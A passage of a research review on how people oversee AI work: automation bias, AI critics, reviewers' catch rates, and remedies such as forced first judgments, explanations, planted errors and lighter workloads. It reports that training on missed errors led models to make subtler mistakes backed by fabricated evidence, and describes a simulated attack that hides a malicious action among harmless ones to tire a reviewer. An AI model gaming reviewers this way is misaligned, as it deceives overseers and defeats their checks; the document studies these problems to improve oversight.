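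As the AI that produces the work improves, a reviewer may therefore trust the work too much and the critic too little, and miss more errors for both reasons. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their critic still raised many invented or trivial problems. Critics that catch more bugs also tend to raise more false ones, so a developer can't easily reduce the false flags without missing more real bugs. Reviewers would plausibly begin to dismiss the flags, but this is a guess that these experiments didn't test. The guess would be wrong if reviewers kept investigating flags just as carefully while most of them turned out to be false.

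A glaring mistake can have a similar effect. In one trivia game, an AI teammate interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ. Its team immediately asked to mute it, which stopped it from answering on its own for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues found that an AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it.

Teams more often muted an AI too late (73% of the time) than too early (18%), but those that muted too early did so about ten questions too soon in a 20-question game. So a visible mistake by a reviewer's AI assistant could occasionally cause the reviewer to miss a lot of good advice. The flood experiment suggests that this loss need not last if people keep seeing the advice. If reviewers quickly returned to relying on the assistant after every glaring error, that would count against the prediction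 of large losses.

People can also stick with a wrong answer because an AI agrees with it. In the tournaments, teams gave an answer before they saw suggestions from two AIs. When a team was wrong, one AI agreed with it and the other AI was correct, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, although siding with the majority can be sensible when nobody knows which AI is better. A reviewer who thinks some code is sound might side with the model that wrote it and dismiss a critic that has found a real bug.

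Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may rely too little on a system because they overestimate their own ability or can't see how the system reached its answer. Across the tournaments, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from a correct suggestion, and a wrong suggestion misled them in 1.7% of cases. The teams were experts working with mediocre AIs, and over-reliance could easily be the more common error among ordinary reviewers of a very good AI.

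### How missed errors become training data

When developers use reviewers' verdicts for training, a wrong answer that a reviewer approves becomes an example of good work. The reward model learns to score similar answers highly, and RLHF then trains the AI to produce more of them. Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't fully remove the problem, because developers still use human judgments to train and evaluate AI raters, as Jain and colleagues point out.

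McAleese and colleagues found mistaken approvals in real training data. They ran their critic on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic flagged a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

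The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers and some contractors may have accepted problems it invented. But for most of the flagged answers, a developer couldn't assume that a second unaided reader would catch the problem, and two people who agree that an answer is flawless may have missed the same thing.

Reviewers are more likely to miss some kinds of errors than others, so 150 bad labels among 10,000 might do more damage than they would if the misses were random. Suppose half of the 200 wrong items contain obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 45%, and half contain subtle ones, of which they catch 5%. The overall catch rate is 25%, the same as after the decline in the example. But reviewers approve 95 of the 100 items with subtle errors, so the reward model learns to score such work almost as highly as correct work.

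Training then rewards the AI for replacing obvious errors with subtle ones. If its next version still makes 200 errors but 180 of them are subtle, reviewers who are as careful as before will catch only 18 of the 200, and the catch rate falls from 25% to 9%. These numbers are invented, but the trained models in Wen and colleagues' study changed in a similar way. They made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and their wrong answers were more consistent and better supported by cherry-picked or fabricated evidence.

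Wrongful rejections also add errors to the training data. If an AI critic's invented bugs led reviewers to reject 1% of the 9,800 sound items, 98 good answers would be labeled bad in the training data. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from the labels but add new, consistent ones, which could make the trained model worse.

Bad labels also distort tests of automated judges. Suppose a developer scores judges by how often they agree with the reviewers' 10,000 verdicts. A perfect judge would score 99.4% against the careful reviewers' verdicts, and a judge that approved everything would score 98.6%. Against the verdicts made after the decline, the perfect judge would score 98.5% and the other judge 99.5%. Once reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors, the judge that approves everything scores higher, so the developer would choose it.

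## Trials of forced first judgments, explanations, confidence displays and training

Developers could try to help reviewers catch more of an AI's errors by withholding its advice until the reviewer has formed a view, explaining the advice, showing the AI's confidence in it, or training reviewers before they start. Researchers have tested all four measures, nearly always in studies that lasted a single session.

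A remedy may reduce over-reliance only by making reviewers more suspicious of all advice, right or wrong, so a drop in over-reliance isn't enough to show that the remedy works. To prevent drift, it also has to keep working after reviewers have got used to both the remedy and an AI that is usually right.

### Forcing people to think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think about it. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such steps with AI advice. They suspected that people seldom weigh each suggestion and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general opinion of it, in which case explanations may go unread and so not help.

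The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing each ingredient from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained why. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and so suggested removing the wrong ingredient.

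The researchers tested three forcing designs. In one, people made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their choice. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once. The researchers also collected answers from people working without AI.

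| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Made the AI's whole swap when it was wrong | – | 30% | 26% |

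The forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the choice of ingredient by 16 points, but the reduction for the whole swap was small enough to be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs were still far less accurate than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with about 72% when they saw the AI's suggestion at once. This loss of roughly five points matters more as an AI improves. If the same changes applied to 10,000 items, of which the AI got 200 wrong, reviewers would make the right decision on 38 more of those 200 but the wrong decision on about 490 more of the rest. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if an uncaught error did at least 13 times as much harm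 as a wrongful rejection. That may be true in many kinds of oversight, but this calculation is much less favourable to forcing than the headline result.

The forcing designs had a smaller effect on user ratings. On a five-point scale, people rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI a little less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but neither difference was significant, and they didn't find the task harder. Buçinca and colleagues' argument for a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity also relies on a correlation between liking or trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong.

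Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of best swaps rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, where the rise was not statistically significant.

Participants in judge-advisor experiments also decide before seeing the advice, as standard. If deciding first reduces over-reliance, those experiments may understate how readily reviewers follow an AI when they see its answer first, as most reviewers of AI work do. But the trial can't show that a first judgment works better than a delay, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

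Each person used a design for only 12 scored meals, and the whole study took about 15 minutes. By her five-hundredth item, a reviewer who must enter a first judgment may have learned to type anything to see the AI's answer.

### Later tests of forcing

Reviewers of an agent's work often judge a plan rather than a single suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on such plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants each reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

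Everyone first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, while another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who considered what might go wrong accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but no group differed significantly from the control. The significant result is also weaker than it looks, because the test treats 285 judgments from only 95 people as independent.

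The paper's analyses also conflict. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, but in a regression, its odds of giving accurate feedback were lower than the control group's. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance, but these results do not establish that. Participants thought the other question was more helpful, so reviewers' opinions may be a poor guide to choosing a remedy.

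The questions may have shown no clear benefit because people answered them after reading the AI's plan and draft, when it was too late to form an independent view. But earlier forcing steps can apparently backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may have worsened automation bias, including a study that had people read, highlight or formulate something themselves first. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians. If a forcing step appears on every item, reviewers could start clicking through it without thinking.

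Giving people more time is a gentler way to encourage thought. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, examines two experiments by Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. In the first, workers had between 10 and 25 seconds per prediction, and those with more time were more likely to reject the AI's wrong predictions, although the result was barely significant. The second compared several ways of allotting time, including giving workers more time when the AI's confidence was low. Collins points out that whenever a design made people follow wrong advice less often, they also followed right advice less often, and accuracy stayed about the same.

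The workers had good reason to follow the AI. The researchers had told them it was 85% accurate, and its record in the training examples matched that figure. But in the main part of the second experiment, it was right only about 60% of the time. Collins argues that people who trust such a record are not biased. They are in much the same position as a reviewer whose AI gets worse after a good start.

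Collins also warns against assuming that people generally follow AI too much. He cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI is the better judge, a remedy that encourages people to overrule it can easily add errors.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

Designers hope explanations will help people notice when an AI's reasoning is faulty. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) with about 100 people in each condition of three tasks. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. Everyone with AI help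 saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the AI's answer.

Adding explanations to the confidence display did not make people significantly more accurate. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with confidence alone and 88% with explanations as well. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong, because people agreed with it more in both cases. For the reviews, highlighting the phrases a person had picked as most convincing worked no better than highlighting phrases picked automatically, so the quality of the explanations was probably not the main problem.

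Book reviews were an exception, as an explanation improved people's performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and they found out after every review whether their answer was right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI make obvious mistakes may have learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also showed people the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Making reviewers doubt the AI's advice doesn't help much if they can't work out the right answer themselves.

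In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations usually fail to reduce over-reliance because they don't make checking easier. People weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, as in the checking rule, so an explanation should help when it saves enough effort.

In one experiment, 340 people received mazes with four possible exits and advice from an AI that chose the right exit 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

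The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium-sized mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares), which take the most work to solve alone. Another 170 people saw the same kind of route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. In an exploratory study, 15 people saw the part of the route beyond the wall in a different colour, and none accepted a wrong exit.

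These results are compatible with Bansal and colleagues'. Highlighted words in a review are reasons to think the AI may be right, but a reader still has to judge the whole review to find out, whereas she can test a route through a maze directly. For a code reviewer, a paragraph on why a change is safe resembles the highlighted words, while a short test she can run herself is closer to the maze route. In the running example, if an explanation halved the effort of checking, a rational reviewer would keep checking until she had seen 31 hits in a row instead of 15.

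The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, however, because every wrong answer came with a route that exposed the error. In other tasks, an AI's explanation may leave out the faulty step or give a plausible but false one. The models Wen and colleagues trained sometimes supported wrong answers with fabricated evidence, which could make the errors harder to find.

Sánchez proposes that AI help works best when people can check it with little effort, and results in medicine fit this idea. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. Radiologists in such programmes can inspect the area the AI has marked. By contrast, when 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. To check a proposed diagnosis,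 a doctor has to do much of the reasoning needed to make one. Sánchez treats this interpretation as a hypothesis, since neither trial tested it and the tasks differ in many other ways.

None of this shows how explanations affect reviewers over time. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback during the main task so that people's opinions of the AI would not change. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback but reported accuracy only for the task as a whole, which took about 15 minutes.

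### Confidence displays

A confidence display can direct a reviewer's effort to the items most likely to be wrong. In each of Bansal and colleagues' sets of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone who checked only those 25 would have done half the work and come across all but one of the errors.

The usefulness of confidence displays depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their model's confidence scores, which were poorly calibrated at first. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable confidence scores are harder to compute for large language models than for earlier systems that made simple predictions.

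It is less clear that people use the scores well. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. But nobody saw the recommendation without the confidence, so the improvement may have come entirely from the recommendation. In Buçinca and colleagues' trial, one of the two comparison designs included a confidence figure when the AI was unsure, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the plain explanation. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw the AI's verdict and stated confidence did worse than unaided raters on the cases the AI got wrong.

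A good confidence display could make reviewers complacent about the AI's confident answers, one of which was wrong in each set of 50. If an AI is nearly always right when it is confident, reviewers will learn to skip its confident answers and miss the few that are wrong. These trials were too short to show whether this happens in practice.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

An overall accuracy rate can correct a reviewer's general opinion of an AI, but she can't use it to decide which items to check. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues tested the effect of disclosing this rate to people. Their 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess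 for each one and could switch to it.

The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. Only some participants learned its accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Guesses switched, accuracy hidden | Guesses switched, accuracy shown | Change in people's accuracy, hidden | Change in people's accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
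| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Disclosing the AI's accuracy significantly reduced switching for the two weaker AIs but made no significant difference for the best one. People who didn't know the accuracy expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they saw. The best AI was right about that often, so disclosing its accuracy added little new information.

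The evidence that disclosure made people more accurate is weaker. Among people advised by the worst AI, those who weren't told how accurate it was went from about 31% correct to 26%, a significant drop, while those who were told stayed at about 25%. Disclosure appears to have prevented a drop, but the uninformed group had further to fall because it started higher, and the two groups finished almost level.

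Some people also ignored the information. With three contestants, a random guess is right a third of the time, so an AI that is right one time in five is worse than guessing. People who knew the AI was this inaccurate still switched to its answer in 14% of cases.

If the AI is good, a correct accuracy figure should make a reviewer check more if a lucky run has made her too optimistic, less if she has been too cautious, and no differently if her opinion is already right. Lu and Yin found that once people had a stated accuracy, their reliance depended mostly on it, so an outdated figure might keep reliance high after an update has made the AI worse.

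The game-show participants made only five decisions about switching, in a study that took about half an hour, so they never saw a long record that could confirm or contradict a stated accuracy.

### Training with failures and training about AI

Reviewers of a reliable AI see few failures at work, so trainers could show them some in advance. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with a simulated process-control system where an automated aid diagnosed faults. Operators who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not, but still incompletely.

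Showing reviewers the AI's failures during training could work by changing what they believe about the AI. If that is all it does, the benefit should fade. In the running example, three misses during training would keep a rational reviewer checking for 48 more items. Someone who reviews hundreds of items a week would soon get through those, which is a reason to plant errors in her ordinary work as well. The benefit might last longer if training taught her to recognise the AI's typical errors, because she would then be more likely to find an error when she does check.

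Seeing automation fail may not be enough to make busy people monitor it well. In the flight simulation, the group that monitored poorly included people whose automated routine failed often.

Another remedy is to teach people about AI in general. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half were offered unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians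 Wrong*.

Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given the unaltered ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the flawed recommendations also made the correct diagnosis their first choice less often (76.1% against 90.5%).

This is evidence that trained physicians can still be vulnerable to wrong advice, but it doesn't show that the training failed. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

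The comparison also mixes two effects. The physicians given flawed recommendations were misled in some cases, but they also lacked the correct advice that the other group received. Even a physician who rejected every planted error could have scored lower than a colleague who was shown the right answer. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled.

Skill at the task offers some protection against wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. All the radiologists began with the ten correct suggestions,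 so the experiment can't show whether this made them more likely to accept the later errors.

For training to work, reviewers also have to apply it when they make decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the time of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common biases. But Sánchez notes that attempts to reduce bias have had inconsistent results in medicine, partly because many diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge. Forced first judgments and warnings about automation bias don't fill those gaps.

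No trial of these remedies followed reviewers through weeks of ordinary work.

| Remedy | Effect | Quality of evidence | Duration tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment, delay or advice on request | Less wrong advice followed, but no gain in overall accuracy | Moderate; later results mixed | About 15 minutes |
| Questions about an AI's plan | No significant difference from control | Weak; analyses conflict | About an hour |
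| Explanations that argue for the AI's answer | More agreement, often even when the AI is wrong | Fairly strong; three tasks | About 15 minutes |
| Explanations that expose errors | Less over-reliance on hard tasks | Moderate; mazes only | About 20 minutes |
| Confidence displays | No clear benefit | Weak; few direct comparisons | About 15 minutes |
| Stated accuracy | Less reliance on AIs that are worse than people expect | Moderate; one experiment | About 30 minutes |
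| Failures during training | More checking afterwards | Limited; one laboratory experiment | Laboratory study only |
| General course on AI | Unknown; trained physicians still did worse with flawed advice | Weak; no untrained group | 75 minutes, after a 20-hour course |

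## Trials of planted errors, feedback, incentives and lighter workloads

Better explanations and training may not help much if a reviewer sees one error in 50 items, never hears about the ones she missed and still has hundreds of items to get through. Developers can also change the job itself by planting known errors in her queue, telling her how her verdicts turned out, holding her accountable for them, or giving her less to review. Researchers have run experiments on planted errors, feedback, accountability, pay and second reviewers, mostly with people searching images. The evidence for sending reviewers fewer items comes mainly from a simulation, and rotating reviewers is supported only by argument.

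### Two uses of planted errors

Many airports plant errors with a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airports use it partly because real threats are so rare that screeners tend to miss them. The projected images make threats more common and give screeners feedback. The system also measures performance by recording the share of projected threats that each screener detects. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum share to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

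When planted errors are used as a treatment, there must be enough of them to change how often reviewers expect an error, which can be far more than is needed to estimate a catch rate.

There is some evidence that the treatment works at airports. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made their work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't check because the system's performance data are classified.

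### What 50 planted errors can reveal

Suppose a developer plants 50 errors among a reviewer's 10,000 items and she catches 35 of them, or 70%. The uncertainty in that figure depends on the number of planted errors, not on the length of the queue:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. (This uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples.)

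The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. If the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones,

real errors present ≈ real errors caught / catch rate on planted errors

A reviewer who caught 140 real errors probably had about 200 in her queue and missed about 60. But a catch rate between 56% and 81% would fit the sample, so she could have missed as few as 33 or as many as 109.

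To detect a decline, the developer needs a second sample. If the reviewer catches 35 of the first 50, she would have to catch only about 25 of the next 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The table assumes that her true catch rate starts at 70%, and shows how often two samples of 50 would reveal a fall:

| True catch rate in the second period | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|
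| 60% | about 18% |
| 50% | about 53% |
| 40% | about 87% |
| 25% | over 99% |

Planted errors are therefore good at revealing a large fall in the catch rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 approvals, where the catch rate fell from 70% to 25%, rechecking 1,000 approved items from each period would barely have detected the change. Planting 50 errors in each period would almost always detect it, but would usually miss a fall of ten percentage points. Detecting a fall that small four times out of five takes about 360 planted errors in each period.

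Samples of this size are also unreliable for judging individuals. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average, and gets 50 planted ones a month, would fall below a 75% standard by chance in nearly one month in five. A developer can pool many reviewers' results to measure the team more precisely, but can't tell from the pooled figure who needs help.

The records also have to be complete. GAO, the US congressional watchdog, found that American airports had not submitted all their threat image projection results to the national database, which limited how the data could be used to train screeners.

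### Plants that give themselves away

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is misleading if they can recognise the errors as plants. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from one European airport, each with a threat projected into it by the screening system. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Overall, they found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images. The problems were much more common when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

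Screeners at this airport detected 88% of projected threats. If they caught all of the 34% that looked unrealistic, they caught about 82% of the rest. The difference is larger for the reviewer who caught 70% of her planted errors, since under the same assumption she would have caught only about 55% of the convincing ones. Projected images that were harder to search also tended to look more realistic, so unrealistic planted errors may also be easier to catch.

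Miss rates can differ widely between tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The European screeners missed only 12% of projected threats, although the two figures come from different places and kinds of test. The US Transportation Security Administration also plants errors by running covert tests at checkpoints. In 2003 the agency regarded these tests as a "snapshot" and not a measure of screeners' performance, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*. A public report by GAO (2019) omits the results of more recent covert tests because they are secret.

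Planted errors can also look realistic without being representative of the AI's real errors. In the earlier example of reviewers who caught 45% of obvious errors but 5% of subtle ones, planting only obvious errors would give a catch rate of 45%, although the true rate was 25%. A developer could plant errors that reviewers had missed and someone else later found. Those plants would be more like the errors that reviewers miss, but they would still leave out the kinds that nobody has found. The developer would also need to update the plants whenever the AI's errors changed.

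The harm a planted error can do if the reviewer approves it depends on the system. A gun projected onto an X-ray image isn't really in the passenger's bag, and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test could not run even if a tester approved them. But a bug planted in real code could reach customers, and a planted wrong answer could become a training example. The developer therefore has to remove every planted error after the reviewer's decision, before anyone else builds on it.

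### Planted errors as a treatment

Most of the evidence that planted errors help people find real ones comes from visual search in the laboratory. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and only one worked. Chen and Howe (2016) describe it in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images each, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback only during the bursts. Participants then did as well when targets were rare as they did during the bursts.

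They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from harmless items stayed about the same, so the bursts had apparently lowered their threshold for reporting a target. Two later studies, one with cytologists and one with airport screeners, found that bursts did improve the ability to tell targets from harmless items.

It isn't clear how long the benefit lasts. Chen and Howe note that it fades over a few dozen trials, while *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that earlier target frequency and feedback had persistent effects on people's judgments of skin lesions. We can't tell from either finding whether bursts would still work after months on the job.

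In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect*, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls. Of the 250 ordinary displays, 10% contained a T. Scattering 50 planted displays through the task, each with a T and followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Showing the 50 planted displays in a single burst worked about equally well, and false alarms stayed rare in both groups.

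However, the benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. In the second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os, and the reverse happened when every planted target was an O. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted target, and did not inspect more shapes overall. If people reviewing AI output respond in the same way, planting arithmetic mistakes in code might not help them find security holes.

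A fourth experiment tested whether the benefit came from feedback. Detection of the more frequently planted target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and feedback did not significantly affect the gain. People seem to have responded mainly to how often they saw the target. Feedback may still be worth giving, because a reviewer who misses a planted error and never hears about it won't learn that errors are common.

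Chen and Howe compared planting targets with a common practice in breast screening, where two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, one person examined each image and used the time saved to examine extra images that all contained a target. Targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images but 44% of the combined set, which works out to about 71 planted images for every 100 ordinary ones.

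In the experiment with the more realistic images, people looked for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. Those who saw planted targets found more real ones than the pairs did, but their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and they were no better at telling targets from other marks. Only 13 people examined images under both arrangements, so the estimates are rough. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

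Becker and colleagues' Ts were easy to recognise once someone looked at them, while the fuzzy discs were easy to confuse with the background. Subtle AI errors are probably more like the discs. Planting many such errors could therefore make reviewers reject sound work more often, along with the errors.

The number of planted errors needed is also a problem. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If an AI gets 2% of 10,000 items wrong, raising the share of wrong items to 25% would take about 3,070 planted errors. Fifty are enough for a rough measurement, but they would raise the share only to about 2.5%, which would hardly change what a reviewer expects to see.

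### Feedback on every verdict

Telling reviewers after each verdict whether they were right can make them less likely to report errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but showed no consistent change in their ability to recognise one. This shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial (95% interval 0.1 to 1.9), perhaps because most of the feedback confirms that nothing was there.

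The result comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in more than feedback. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, and the reported shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, a possible sign of publication bias. The finding does, however, agree with the experiments on coloured dots.

Feedback can also reduce wrongful rejections and stop reviewers from judging an AI by how often it agrees with them. A developer who mainly wants reviewers to miss fewer errors might do better to tell them only about the ones they missed, whether planted or discovered later. Another option is to summarize feedback occasionally. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from feedback at the end of a block of trials, but all six estimates came from one publication.

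False feedback can also make people report more targets, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers told people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers were misses, which improved detection. In another, exaggerated feedback about missed tumours made people too ready to report tumours. A developer who lied to reviewers in this way would probably get more wrongful rejections, and would lose the reviewers' trust if they found out.

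### Accountability and pay

Reviewers might check more carefully if they expected to answer for their mistakes. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this on two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* and, as the title indicates, concluded that accountability reduces the bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) later found that accountability improved performance, according to a thesis by Wilkins. Wilkins also notes that there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

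A test with pilots was less encouraging. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in scenarios where they could rely on the automation too much. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did perform better, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. If so, a manager couldn't get the same benefit by telling reviewers that they are responsible.

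Being watched may help a little. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested financial incentives. The analysis of the first experiment covered 85 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and then judged again. Forty expected fixed pay. The other 45 could lose bonus money for each wrong answer, 80 cents on half of the items and 10 cents on the rest. The researchers chose items so that the AI was wrong about half the time, and they gave no feedback.

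People with a bonus at risk changed their answers more often than people on fixed pay (16.3% of the time against 11.6%), but they were no more accurate (49% against 48%). On high-stakes items, they switched to correct advice significantly more often, though the effect was tiny, and resisted wrong advice about equally well. On low-stakes items, they resisted wrong advice less well. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure improves how people use AI advice, but these results suggest at least as strongly that it made people rely on the advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

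Rewards have had clearer effects in visual search, where *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that they reduce the low-prevalence effect. An AI developer could pay reviewers for each planted error they catch, but unless it also penalised wrongful rejections, reviewers could earn the bonus by rejecting everything that looks slightly odd.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes removing incentives to approve, such as targets for the volume of work completed, and keeping people from reviewing work that they benefit from approving. Under the checking rule, both changes should make checking more attractive, but the paper offers arguments rather than trials. It also proposes that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. It warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure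 can lose its value once people work to improve their score.

### Fewer escalations

If careful checking tires people, sending them fewer items could help them catch more problems. The main support for this is Turan's simulation, in which a reviewer who grew tired let through a greater number of dangerous actions when a guard program escalated everything for review.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the guard escalates 88% of harmless actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalates 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker adds about 100. The lower rate only delays the attack, which succeeds roughly 80% of the time at either rate once there are about 250 harmless actions. These results depend on the same assumed fatigue curve, which Turan suggests measuring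 in real reviewers.

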